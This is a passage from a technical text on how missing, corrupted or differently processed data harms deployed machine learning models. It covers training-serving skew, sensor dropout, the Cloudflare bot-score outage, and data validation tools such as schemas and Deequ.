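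In their model, each recorded feature is the true feature multiplied by a mask ξ, which is 1 if the value gets through and 0 if it does not:

X* = ξX.

In missingness shift, P(X,Y) stays the same but the distribution of the missingness mask ξ changes. Zhou and colleagues prove that this is a form of covariate shift if the model also receives ξ and the gaps are random or depend only on features that are always present. The distribution of the outcome given the recorded values and the mask then stays the same, so the best predictor does too.

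If the pipeline in the failed-join example uses an indicator to mark the 500 rows where the join failed, an operator can ignore the zeros in those rows and flag only the 100 customers confirmed to be inactive. Half of them leave, so precision returns to 50%. But recall falls to 50 out of 140, or 36%, because nobody knows which of the 500 customers in the marked rows are inactive. The indicator keeps the model from misreading a gap, but it cannot supply the lost value. If the training data had no gaps, the model has not learned to use the indicator, so someone has to write a rule for handling marked rows. The proof does not apply to the brain-injury example, because the gaps there depended on the outcome.

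Without indicators, Zhou and colleagues show, missingness shift is neither covariate shift nor label shift, and an unadjusted linear model can do arbitrarily worse than a constant guess. In a simple version of their example, X₁ is a random quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and

X₂ = −3X₁ + noise, Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where each noise term also has variance 1. The contributions of X₁ to Y cancel, so Y has a variance of only 2, and always guessing its average gives a mean squared error of 2. A model trained on complete data correctly learns 3X₁ + X₂. If X₁ then disappears and the pipeline writes zeros, the model predicts X₂ alone, without the term that used to offset it. Its mean squared error is 10, five times that of the constant guess, and larger coefficients make the ratio as large as one likes.

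Operators cannot generally work out from the recorded data how many values are missing. A feature that is truly 1 for half of all people, with half of those values lost, looks the same as one that is truly 1 for a quarter of people with nothing lost. But they can estimate how much the loss has grown since the reference period, from the shares of nonzero values:

r = 1 − P_E(X* ≠ 0) / P_R(X* ≠ 0).

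In the failed-join example, the nonzero share falls from 80% to 40%, so r is 50%, equal to the share of rows that failed. The operator can then delete a random half of the nonzero values in the labelled reference data and train a new model on the result. The method assumes that the population has stayed the same. If half of the active customers had really stopped listening, r would also be 50%.

On three public datasets with artificial outcomes and gaps, such corrections helped linear models. On one set of bank data, a linear model's error fell from 37.1% of the outcome's variance to 33.8%, as good as a model trained on labelled data with the new pattern of gaps. The corrections failed on real intensive care records from two hospitals. A model from one hospital predicted deaths at the other with an AUC of 59.3%, and the two corrections lowered this to 54.0% and 55.5%. Zhou and colleagues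 point out that the hospitals probably also had different patients, and that doctors order tests based on a patient's condition, so the gaps were unlikely to be random.

### Removing inputs from working models

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse trained models perform when inputs are removed. It tested 24 models on 12 tables of data, filling each removed column with its training average or most frequent category. On yes-or-no tasks, LightGBM, a widely used model built from decision trees, lost 6.5% of its accuracy when a fifth of the columns were removed and 19.2% when two fifths were. NODE, a neural network, lost 0.9% and 3.1%. The loss rose roughly in line with how strongly the missing columns correlated with the outcome, so the number of missing columns alone is a poor guide to the harm.

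The choice of filler can matter as much as the choice of model. In *SHIFT* (2026), a study of cancer survival, a second group of patients lacked 175 of the 197 genetic features used in training. One model scored 0.437 when the researchers filled the gaps from similar patients and 0.553 when they used averages. The study's own method, which needs no filler, reached 0.570, as did a standard statistical model with averages. If the score is the concordance index usual in such studies, guessing would achieve 0.5, so no filler made up for the missing features.

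Self-driving cars can lose a whole stream of data at once. Many detect objects by combining cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) compares ten detectors that use both, on recorded drives. The measure is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. The detectors scored between 64 and 71 with all sensors working, and between 54 and 64 with every camera image set to zero. With the lidar data removed, six of the ten scored 0.2 or less. A detector designed for cameras alone scored 34.9 in the same comparison, so the images still contained useful information. The six detectors could not use it without lidar, presumably because they had never had to in training.

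Training on incomplete data helps a detector work when a sensor's data is missing. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on equal shares of examples with both lidar and cameras, with lidar only, and with cameras only. The detector scored 20.0 without lidar, compared with 1.1 for the standard version, and 64.5 without cameras, compared with 56.4. With both sensors working, it scored no lower than the standard version on this measure. *MambaFusion* (2026) also trained its detector with randomly missing sensors, and reports that it kept 67% of its score without lidar and 85% without cameras.

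Training for missing sensors did little to help with late data. Essl and colleagues also put the two sensors out of step in time, so that each sent normal-looking data from a slightly different moment. On a broader detection score, the standard detector fell from 70.3 to 46.8 in the worst case, and the one trained for missing sensors fell to 47.1. Both streams were present, so the detector had no missing input to compensate for.

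Detection scores also do not fully predict how a car will drive. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) disturbed camera and lidar data while a complete system was steering. The system sometimes failed without severe damage to the lidar detector's output and sometimes withstood such damage, and some runs started well and went wrong later. *MambaFusion* claims that its detector preserves "essential safety margins" when a sensor fails, but a detection score cannot establish this.

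Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can give a normal-looking answer when the image is missing, which makes the fault harder to notice than when a detector finds nothing. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested these models by asking questions about driving with completely black images. Many showed no clear drop in performance, apparently because they relied on hints in the question and on the most common answer, such as that a vehicle is going ahead. Without this test, an engineer could mistake the steady performance for robustness.

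Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, likewise found that six openly available models made confident driving decisions from a blank input. Their main test accepted only "yes" or "no", so the models could not flag the blank input. Adding that option may not be enough, because in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models often answered that a partial set of camera views was enough to settle a driving question, even though the missing views changed their answer to that question.

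Alternatively, software outside the model can track which data has arrived. The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives every sensor stream a flag, which is 1 while the signal is valid and current and 0 after a dropout or a timeout. The car makes an emergency stop if it loses the motion sensor or the wheel-speed signal, or if satellite and lidar positioning fail together. If it loses only a separate velocity sensor, it continues in a restricted mode. The timeout matters because a frozen signal still contains plausible numbers, so the software can detect that they are wrong only by checking their age.

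## How corrupted or differently processed data reaches the model

A value can arrive on time and in the right field but mean something different from what it meant in training. The pipeline then has no missing value to fill in, and the value it receives may look ordinary. Some of these faults begin with a change made after training. Others exist from the first day of deployment because different programs prepare the training data and the live data.

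### Valid values with a changed meaning

Suppose the music service's app starts logging listening time in seconds instead of minutes. Ten hours of listening in a month is now recorded as 36,000 instead of 600. A linear model multiplies this value by a fixed weight, so its scores become extreme and somebody may notice. A decision tree only compares the value with thresholds. If the tree treats anyone above 300 as a regular listener, anyone who listens for more than five minutes a month now qualifies, and nearly every user gets the unremarkable score of a regular listener. Confusing two currencies of similar value, such as dollars and euros, is harder to spot because most amounts stay within their usual range.

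Models usually receive categories as numbers. Suppose the software numbers payment methods alphabetically, with card as 0, invoice as 1 and PayPal as 2. The company then introduces bank transfers, and a scheduled job rebuilds the list. Bank transfer becomes 0 and every other code moves up by one. The model still uses the old codes, so it treats people who pay by card as if they paid by invoice, and the only code it hasn't seen before is 3, which now means PayPal.

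The feature vector has a similar weakness, because it is a list of numbers without names. If a new version of the job puts skipped songs before saved songs, the model applies each count's weight to the other. Swapping age with monthly plays would soon produce an impossible age, such as 400, but two counts of similar size can be swapped without producing any impossible value.

Duplicated rows distort totals. If the payments table has two rows for each user who has changed cards, joining it to the table of plays matches each of those users' plays to both rows. This doubles their play counts but leaves their average song length unchanged. If the original dataset contains duplicates, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by memorising them.

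Time zone errors mostly affect features that describe when things happen. Suppose the app logs times in UTC, the international reference time, and the job reads them as local time. If a listener in Los Angeles plays a song at 8 p.m. in summer, the job records the play at 3 a.m. the next day. Her 30-day play count hardly changes, but her evening plays are counted as night plays, and some of her Friday plays as Saturday plays. The error varies with location, so it could look on a chart as if Californians had changed their habits.

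Programs differ in how they store and resize images. Some store the colour of a pixel in the order red, green, blue, and others in the order blue, green, red. Mixing up the two orders turns a red sign blue, but it leaves the image size, the average of all the numbers and every grey object unchanged. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, a program that halves its width by keeping every second pixel produces solid black or solid white, while a program that averages neighbouring pixels produces grey. The difference between resizing methods is smaller in ordinary photographs, but it affects the fine textures and edges that a model may rely on.

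In many of these cases the pipeline applies a fixed function to the true value, X* = g(X), such as g(x) = 60x for the change from minutes to seconds. An engineer who knows g can often reverse it and recover the true value, which is impossible when the value is lost. Recovery is harder when only some rows have the fault, such as while users gradually install a new version of the app. A recorded 300 may then mean 300 minutes or 300 seconds, and the engineer can tell only if the pipeline also recorded the app version. A schema would catch the 400-year-old user and the unknown payment code, but not a plausible number in the wrong unit.

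### Two programs for one feature

Training-serving skew often arises because two groups of people write code for the same feature. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the Brazilian bank Nubank, describes the usual arrangement. Data scientists compute features from stored tables to train a model. Engineers then write separate code that computes those features inside live services, often in another programming language. Almeida names miscommunication between the groups as the main cause of skew and gives several examples:

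| Feature in training | Feature in operation | Error in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the past 30 days | Purchases in the past 15 days | Too low |
| Settled card purchases in the past month | All card purchases in the past month | Sometimes too high |
| Transfers in the past 24 hours | Transfers since midnight | Too low for many customers |
| Null when a list is empty | Zero when a list is empty | Wrong only for customers with an empty list |

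The error in the count of transfers depends on the time of day. If a customer makes transfers at a steady rate, the live feature is 9/24 (37.5%) of the correct value at 9 a.m. and 23/24 (96%) at 11 p.m. An engineer who compared the two versions late in the evening would find them almost equal.

Almeida also counts cases in which the features are correct but the model scores the wrong events. A bank may train a model on customers' first loans and mistakenly use it for later loans too, or train a fraud model on online purchases and apply it to purchases in shops.

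Skew can also appear long after a successful launch, when another team changes a service that supplies a feature. That team may not know that a model depends on the service. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of machine learning engineers, found that much knowledge about pipelines was undocumented "tribal knowledge". It attributes this to a conflict between fixing a pipeline quickly and writing down every change.

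### Information from the wrong time

Two programs with identical logic can produce different results if they read the data at different times. Suppose a user plays songs offline on 28 May and her phone uploads the records on 2 June. A model that scored her on 1 June had no access to those plays. An engineer who builds a training set in August finds the plays dated 28 May and includes them in the user's play count for 1 June. A model trained on this set learns from more complete counts than it will receive in operation.

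Data leakage is a more serious version of this problem, in which a training feature contains information from after the prediction time. Suppose the training job looks up each user's current plan in the accounts table. Users who cancelled months ago now have the free plan, so the plan seems to predict cancellation almost perfectly. The same job prepared the test set, so testing doesn't reveal the error. In deployment, everyone whose subscription is about to expire still has a paid plan, so the feature can't distinguish those who will cancel from those who won't.

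Leakage is easier to notice when the future information does not yet exist at prediction time. Almeida advises engineers to suspect leakage if a feature is null for every live prediction, whereas occasional nulls are more likely to come from timeouts or software errors. Discovering the problem late can cause a project to fail. In a separate post on why projects fail, Almeida describes a team that had to remove features that were unavailable in real time, which left the model too inaccurate to use.

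### One hospital model, two pipelines

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much of a model's drop in performance came from its data infrastructure. The model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The team trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, using data from a research warehouse where records arrived between a day and a week after staff entered them. This was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a second pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours. For a year, the team used this pipeline to calculate scores for all eligible patients, without showing the scores to medical staff.

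A comparison of the live results with the previous year's warehouse results would have mixed two changes, because both the year and the pipeline were different. The team therefore waited and extracted the same live year again from the warehouse. With A for the AUC, the total loss then splits into two parts:

A(old year, warehouse) − A(new year, live) = [A(old year, warehouse) − A(new year, warehouse)] + [A(new year, warehouse) − A(new year, live)].

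The first bracketed expression is the effect of time, and the second is the effect of infrastructure. The team also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 77.8% | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 78.3% | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live pipeline | 76.7% | 0.189 |

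The AUC fell by 1.1 points in total, with time raising it by 0.5 and infrastructure lowering it by 1.6. The Brier score worsened mainly because of time, which accounts for 0.023 of the deterioration, compared with 0.003 for infrastructure. The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap mainly to infrastructure, but this is true only of the model's ability to rank patients, and even there the evidence is weak. Only 188 patients in the live year had the infection, the 95% confidence interval for the total change in AUC runs from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 5.6, and the infrastructure effect was not statistically significant. The model's scores were useful for ranking patients but not as probabilities. Fewer than 1% of patients developed the infection, so predicting the average rate for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.007, far better than the model's.

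The study gives firmer evidence that the two pipelines produced different data for the same patients. Of the model's 8,070 features, 77% differed on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live features at a time with the warehouse values and remeasured the AUC on the first half of the live year. Replacing the medication history raised it from 76.9% to 78.7%. Replacing the current medications added 0.5 points, and most other groups made almost no difference. Replacing the vital signs lowered the AUC by 0.3 points, so the warehouse values were not always better.

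Some differences came from the team's own code. The hospital's record system sent the same patient locations to both pipelines, but the pipelines converted them into codes differently. Other differences arose because hospital records change after they are first entered. Doctors cancel and change medication orders, and the flag for an abnormal laboratory result could appear up to a day after the result itself. The warehouse contained the later, corrected version, which nobody had at the time of the prediction. The team therefore replaced medication orders with records of medications that staff had given, which become available later but change less afterwards.

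The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. In 46 cases, a patient's highest scores from the two pipelines differed by more than 0.5, and 41 of those patients had been in hospital during many of the failures.

### Making training data match live data

The simplest way to prevent inconsistencies between two programs is to use one program for both jobs. Many companies use a feature store, a platform that holds a single definition of each feature and supplies its values for both training and live predictions. Almeida warns in his post that a feature store can slow predictions, and that teams may have to wait for the platform's owners to add what they need. Debugging can also become harder at first, because the code that retrieves the features is no longer in the team's own service.

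Identical preprocessing can still produce different features if the input records differ. The Michigan team applied the same preprocessing to the data from both pipelines, but most features still differed on some days because the extracted records were different.

Logging features as served solves this problem more directly. The serving software saves each feature vector at the moment of prediction, with an identifier and the time. When the outcome is known, engineers add it to the saved vector to make a training example, so the model learns from exactly what the live system delivered. However, a new feature has no history in the log, so the team must wait for examples to accumulate. The log also preserves any fault in the live code. If a model is trained on the faulty data, a later repair changes the data it receives, as happened after retraining on the failed join.

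Even a team that trains on warehouse data can use the log to look for skew. Almeida recommends running the training code for the same customers and dates, then comparing its values with the logged ones. For each feature, engineers can plot the share of exact matches and the average size and percentiles of the differences. A sudden fall in matches that does not recover usually means a service supplying the feature has changed. The comparison should allow for small rounding differences between programming languages and keep cases that appear on only one side, since those may show that the model is scoring events it was never meant for. Teams can do all this before launch in shadow mode, in which the model makes live predictions that nobody acts on.

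This comparison checks the two values for each customer, so it can reveal a stale snapshot even when the overall distribution is unchanged. But if a source table already contains times in the wrong zone, both programs will read the same wrong times and their values will match.

Where no log exists, engineers can reconstruct past features with a point-in-time join. For a prediction at time t, the join uses only records that satisfy

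event time ≤ t and arrival time ≤ t.

In the offline-listening example, the event-time condition alone would allow a prediction for 1 June to use the plays of 28 May. The arrival-time condition excludes them because the phone uploaded them on 2 June. The join works only if the database keeps arrival times and old versions of each record. Many databases overwrite this information, and Ötles and colleagues call for systems that can show what a hospital database contained at any past moment.

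### Searching for the most harmful corruption

Engineers often test a pipeline's tolerance for bad data by deleting or changing values at random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* that random errors are too mild a test because real errors follow patterns. In 398 public census tables, they tried to predict which values in a column were missing by using the other columns. The predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the columns with missing values.

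The program SAVAGE searches for the pattern of errors in training data that most harms the resulting model. The user chooses a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or missing rows) and a limit on the share of rows corrupted, such as 10%. A pattern consists of conditions on certain columns and a probability of corruption for the rows that meet them. SAVAGE starts with conditions on single columns and adjusts their ranges and probabilities, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next. In each trial it corrupts the training data, runs the whole pipeline, including data cleaning and training, and evaluates the model on test data. It keeps the most harmful patterns, adds a condition on another column to each, and repeats the search until the damage stops growing.

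By default SAVAGE leaves the test data clean, so in most of the experiments models learn from faulty records and are tested on correct ones. In one experiment, a logistic regression model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. By corrupting 10% of the training rows, SAVAGE lowered the model's AUC to 58%. The worst of 100 random corruptions of the same size left it at 85%.

The effect of missing values depends on which rows lose them. In the failed-join example, half of the 200 inactive customers leave, as do 5% of the 800 active ones. Suppose the pipeline loses the activity field in 100 training rows and fills it with "active", the most common value. If the losses are random, they affect about 20 inactive customers, of whom 10 leave. The recorded rates of leaving are then 50% for inactive customers and 50/820, or 6%, for active ones, so the model still learns that inactive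 customers are more likely to leave. If the losses instead affect exactly the 100 inactive customers who leave, the recorded rates are 0% for inactive customers and 140/900, or 16%, for active ones, so the model learns that inactive customers are less likely to leave.

Patterns written by experts can miss such cases. On a diabetes dataset, SAVAGE found that the worst gaps were in the records of diabetic patients with no family history of the disease and at most two pregnancies. The model's F1 score fell from 0.95 on clean data to 0.81 with a 10% budget and 0.36 with a 30% budget. An earlier benchmark with hand-written patterns had reported 0.88 and 0.87.

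Corrupted training data can also break statistical guarantees. Zhu and colleagues tested two methods that put a range around each prediction, with a guarantee that the range will contain the true value 95% of the time. When the training data was corrupted, the ranges contained the true value 91.7% of the time for one method and 89% for the other, which was designed for missing values.

SAVAGE finds a worst case but does not estimate how often it would occur. To save time, it searches only missing-value patterns that depend on the outcome, because these tend to be the most harmful. Such patterns do exist, as with the brain-injury patients who could not say what medicines they took, but someone who knows how the data were collected has to judge whether a particular pattern is realistic. An engineer can then use the realistic patterns to decide which fields most need checking.

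### The Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, a duplicated list of features disrupted much of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. One of its machine learning models gives each request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers can write rules that block requests with certain scores. The model depends on a file that lists its features, which a database query generated every five minutes. Cloudflare sent this file to every machine in its network so the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

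The query retrieved the columns of a particular table without specifying a database. This had worked because the account that ran the query could see only the columns in the "default" database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that accounts could also see the underlying tables, which were in another database. The query then returned columns from both databases, and the feature file filled with duplicates.

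The software reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use, and the new file exceeded that limit. Exactly doubling 60 features would give only 120. Cloudflare said the query's results "more than" doubled but did not give the final number.

The effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that every request passes through, they were using. The new version had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors received error pages. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while those who did not use the score noticed nothing. Because the old version returned no errors, a chart of error rates would not have shown the problem. With a separate marker for "no score available", each customer could have decided how to handle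 requests without a score.

The failure was intermittent at first because engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually across a cluster of database machines. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one when it ran elsewhere, so the network could fail, recover five minutes later and fail again. Once every machine had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

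Cloudflare's network alternately failed and recovered. Internal errors do not usually go away on their own, so the investigators suspected an attack that overwhelmed the network with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, then went down as well. This was a coincidence, but some of the team took it as further evidence of an attacker. The earliest visible symptom was also misleading. Errors rose in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, and engineers first tried to relieve that service by limiting accounts and redirecting traffic.

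According to the incident timeline, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. At 13:05 the team moved Workers KV and a login service to the older proxy, which reduced the harm. By 13:37 it was confident that the feature file was the cause. It stopped generating new files at 14:24 and had distributed an earlier, correct file by 14:30, although the last services did not recover until 17:06. Cloudflare has since said that it will check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from users, and add more switches that can turn a feature off across the whole network.

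### Outages in one Google pipeline

A database permission, not the model, caused the Cloudflare outage. Google's experience suggests that causes outside the model are common. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the pipeline being distributed across many machines. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning. Huyen's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* gives the count as 60 of 96, or 62.5%.

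*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer, classifies 30% of the outages in the same study as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. The count of 60 leaves 37.5% for machine learning, so McGlohon may have used a stricter definition. Her examples of ordinary causes include poorly tested new software, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems. *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) adds that once a model is stable, a drop in its quality is often due to a stalled pipeline, a shortage of computing resources or a wrong setting in the serving software.

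These figures come from a single pipeline at a company with unusual engineering resources, and they cover only outages that people noticed and investigated. They therefore probably undercount silent faults, such as a changed unit or a feature that covers 15 days instead of 30. They are still a good reason to check the pipeline before retraining a model, but they don't reliably show how often each kind of fault occurs.

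## Checking data before the model uses it

Data validation means checking each batch of data before the model scores it or learns from it. Software compares the batch with written rules or earlier data, which can catch many faults but misses any that look normal by that comparison. Validation needs no labels, so it can stop a bad batch long before anyone could measure the model's accuracy on it.

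### Writing a schema and applying it

A schema is a written statement of which fields the data must contain, with their types, ranges and permitted values. Teams usually build and use one in these steps:

1. A program reads past data from a period without known faults. For each field it records the type, how often the value is missing, the smallest and largest values and, if there are only a few, the list of values.
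2. The program turns these facts into draft rules.
3. A person who knows the data corrects the draft.
4. For each new batch, the program computes the same facts and compares them with the rules.
5. If a rule fails, the pipeline blocks the whole batch, quarantines the offending rows, or lets the data through and alerts someone.
6. If the failure reflects a legitimate change, a person updates the schema.

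The third step matters because new data can contain valid values that the sample lacks. If the oldest user in the sample is 84, the draft rejects the first user who is 85. Faults in the sample also make the draft too permissive. If the app used to record unknown ages as 0, the draft permits an age of 0.

Here is a short schema for the music service's table of expiring subscriptions, with a batch that fails it:

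| Field | Rule | Tuesday's batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 8,000 to 12,000 rows | 10,140 rows | Pass |
| User identifier | Never missing, no duplicates | 30 identifiers appear twice | Fail |
| Age | 13 to 110, missing in at most 5% of rows | Missing in 3%, one user aged 400 | Fail |
| Payment method | Card, invoice or PayPal | 212 rows with "bank transfer" | Fail |
| Plays in past 30 days | 0 to 20,000, never missing | 0 to 9,400, with 60% zeros | Pass |
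| Minutes listened in past 30 days | 0 to 43,200, never missing | 0 to 31,000 | Pass |

The impossible age affects one row, which the pipeline can quarantine. The duplicates suggest a faulty join that may also have doubled some play counts, so the batch should wait until someone has checked it. The bank transfers are real, so the schema needs to permit them as a new value. The model's training data did not include that payment method, so somebody must still decide how to treat those customers.

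Quarantining also has drawbacks. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* points out that a rejected record gets no prediction, so the system needs a fallback, such as a simpler rule or an earlier model. In training data, quarantining the 212 rows would remove every customer who pays by bank transfer, which is worse than losing a random 2% of customers.

Even a crude rule can prevent serious damage. For example, a limit on the number of rows would have stopped Cloudflare's oversized feature file before it reached the network.

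### Values that pass and are still wrong

A range rule catches a fault only if the fault pushes a value outside the range. On Tuesday, the join from the earlier example failed again, and 60% of users in the batch had a play count of zero, compared with the normal 20%. The play counts still passed the check because zero is a permitted value.

*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) defines a value as syntactically accurate if it belongs to the permitted set and semantically accurate if it is true of the real object. If blue is a permitted value, a red product recorded as blue is syntactically accurate but semantically inaccurate. Models depend on semantic accuracy, but a schema mostly tests whether values are permitted.

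Whether the rule for minutes listened catches a change of units can depend on luck, because it matters which way the units change. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so no true value can be higher. If the app starts logging seconds, everyone who listens for more than 12 hours a month exceeds the limit and the batch fails at once. If the app had instead always logged seconds, with a limit of 2,592,000, and then switched to minutes, every value would be one sixtieth of what it should be and would still pass.

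Engineers can narrow the ranges, but narrower ranges also reject more unusual customers whose data are correct. Other kinds of rule catch some of what ranges miss:

- A rule about the whole batch, such as "at most 30% zeros", catches the failed join. It also fails if people really do stop listening.
- A rule that links two fields can expose a wrong unit. A user with 200 plays and 10 minutes of listening has played songs of three seconds on average.
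- A rule about the time of the newest event catches a stale snapshot, whose values are all plausible.

Someone has to think of each rule beforehand, so a schema tends to grow after incidents.

### Systems at Google and Amazon

Google built schema checks into its machine learning platform. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that input errors can cancel any gains from better algorithms, and that training and serving data are therefore production assets. Their system infers a schema from the training data, which includes types, rules for missing values, and loose bounds, such as a rule that ages can't be negative. It also compares the training data with the data that reach the deployed model to find training-serving skew, allowing for expected differences such as the absence of labels in live data. The paper reports that hundreds of Google's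 product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day. This is evidence that the method works at scale, but it doesn't show what share of faults the system caught.

Amazon's library Deequ lets engineers write "unit tests" for data, modelled on the small automated tests that programmers write for code. Its rules, called constraints, are declarative, so the engineer states what should be true and the software works out how to compute it. In an example from Schelter and colleagues, which uses a log from a video platform, one constraint required the combination of customer, country, device and title to be unique, and another required every priority to be "hi" or "lo". The first failed because only 99.67% of records were unique, and the second because only 83.3% had a permitted value. Deequ reports these percentages with the failures, so the engineer can see how far each constraint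 was from passing.

Deequ can also update its measurements as a dataset grows, without rereading old data. For completeness, the share of values that are present, it needs only four counts:

completeness = (present_old + present_new) / (rows_old + rows_new).

Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 old rows contain an age, but only 400 of 1,000 new rows do. Completeness over the whole table falls from 98% to 92.7%, but completeness in the new batch is only 40%. An engineer who watched only the total could overlook a serious fault, so Deequ reports both figures. In *Differential Data Quality Verification on Partitioned Data*, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues later revised how the library computes its measurements for datasets stored in separate parts, such as one for each day.

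Deequ reduces the work of writing constraints by suggesting some from a sample of the data. Schelter and colleagues tested these suggestions on 50,000 Reddit comments and 5,180 Twitter users, generating them from 10% of each dataset and testing them on the other 90%. All the suggestions for Reddit held. On Twitter, the suggested list of ten languages covered 99.1% of the remaining users but omitted rare ones such as Turkish and Hungarian. Deequ also suggested that every user's number of posts should be unique, which was true of only 64% of the values in the test data. A second model, which predicted uniqueness partly from column names, correctly gave that suggestion a probability of 2%, but it gave only 1% to users' screen names, which were unique.

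This experiment tested whether the suggested constraints accept ordinary data from the same collection. The researchers did not insert any faults, so the experiment did not measure how many faults the constraints would catch. It also did not test whether the constraints would still hold a year later.

Deequ has one constraint for catching values that are valid but wrong. It trains a small model to predict one column from others and raises an alert if the predictions get worse. On 845,000 fashion products, the model predicted the brand from the name, description and other text with an F1 score of 99.5%. If a faulty job shuffled the brands, each would still be a permitted value, but the score would fall sharply, although a few wrong brands would hardly change it.

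### Data contracts

A schema helps most when the people who can repair the data also see the failures. Schelter and colleagues report that Amazon's teams benefited when the producers and users of a dataset ran the same checks. A producer could adopt a check written by a team further down the pipeline and stop publishing the data when the check failed.

Many companies formalise this arrangement as a data contract, an agreement between the team that produces a dataset and the teams that use it. A contract typically lists the fields, their meanings and units, how soon the data must arrive, and how much notice the producer must give before changing anything. A program can enforce some of these terms but may be unable to verify others, such as "listening time is in minutes", which is why it is important to state them in the contract.

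At the music service, a contract would have required the payments team to announce bank transfers before introducing them. It would have prevented the failed join only if the producer had also checked the share of zeros. People also have to keep contracts up to date, which is difficult where teams leave so much of what they know about pipelines unwritten.

### Checks written by language models

Writing rules by hand for thousands of fields takes a long time. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a short paper about the Deequ library, listed automatically generating tests for particular kinds of model as future work. Recent systems use language models to write checks, and some write them for Deequ itself, so they extend the older libraries more than they replace them.

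*PrismaDV* (2026) starts from the source code of the program that will use the data. It profiles a sample of the data and finds which columns the code reads. A language model then infers what the code assumes about those columns, writes each assumption in plain language, and translates it into a check for Deequ or Great Expectations, another validation library. The system links each check to the code behind it, so an engineer can see why the check exists. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), a demonstration of the same system, adds a tool that refines the language model's instructions using the results of checks and tasks in production.

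Reading a job's code can reveal rules that past data would not. For example, a job that divides a user's plays by the number of days since they joined will fail for someone who joined today, even if the past data contains no such user. The code also shows which columns the job ignores, and a team needs no alerts for those.

This approach is limited when the data feed a trained model, because the code may pass a column to the model without specifying whether the values should be in minutes or seconds. That information is in the training data. PrismaDV's last step ensures that the checks are valid code, but they can still enforce a wrong rule. To compare generated checks with handwritten ones, researchers need to insert known faults into real batches and count both the faults caught and the sound batches rejected.

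A related method looks for rules that link several columns. In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model proposes rules from column descriptions and sampled rows, and writes a function that marks each row as passing or failing. The software runs this function on the full table and counts the failures, and the model may revise the rule a limited number of times. The researchers built the method to produce realistic artificial data, but a pipeline could also use such rules to check incoming data. Testing the rules on the full table removes those that the data contradict, but it cannot remove a rule that held throughout the past data by coincidence, and it may reject a correct rule because those data contain errors.

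### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that 1 batch in 100 is corrupt, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of sound batches. The formula for the clinic's alarms then gives the precision, or share of alerts that are correct:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

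For a pipeline with one batch a day, this means about three real alerts and 18 false ones a year, which an engineer could tolerate. Someone responsible for 100 such pipelines would receive about six alerts a day, five of them false.

For 10,000 batches, of which 100 are corrupt, a lower false-positive rate has these effects:

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
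| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Such low rates are hard to achieve when a team checks many features separately. A common rule flags a feature if its daily average is more than three standard deviations from its usual value. If the daily averages follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days, so a team checking 20,000 features would get an average of 54 false flags a day. In practice, engineers estimate the mean and standard deviation from recent data, and with only seven earlier days, the uncertainty in those estimates raises the chance to about 3%, or roughly 600 false flags a day. Raising the limit to four standard deviations would still produce about 190 a day.

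Many features are also correlated. A video service may record whether a user watched for one second, two seconds and five seconds. A single harmless change in viewing then sets off all three alerts.

### Comparing each day with earlier days

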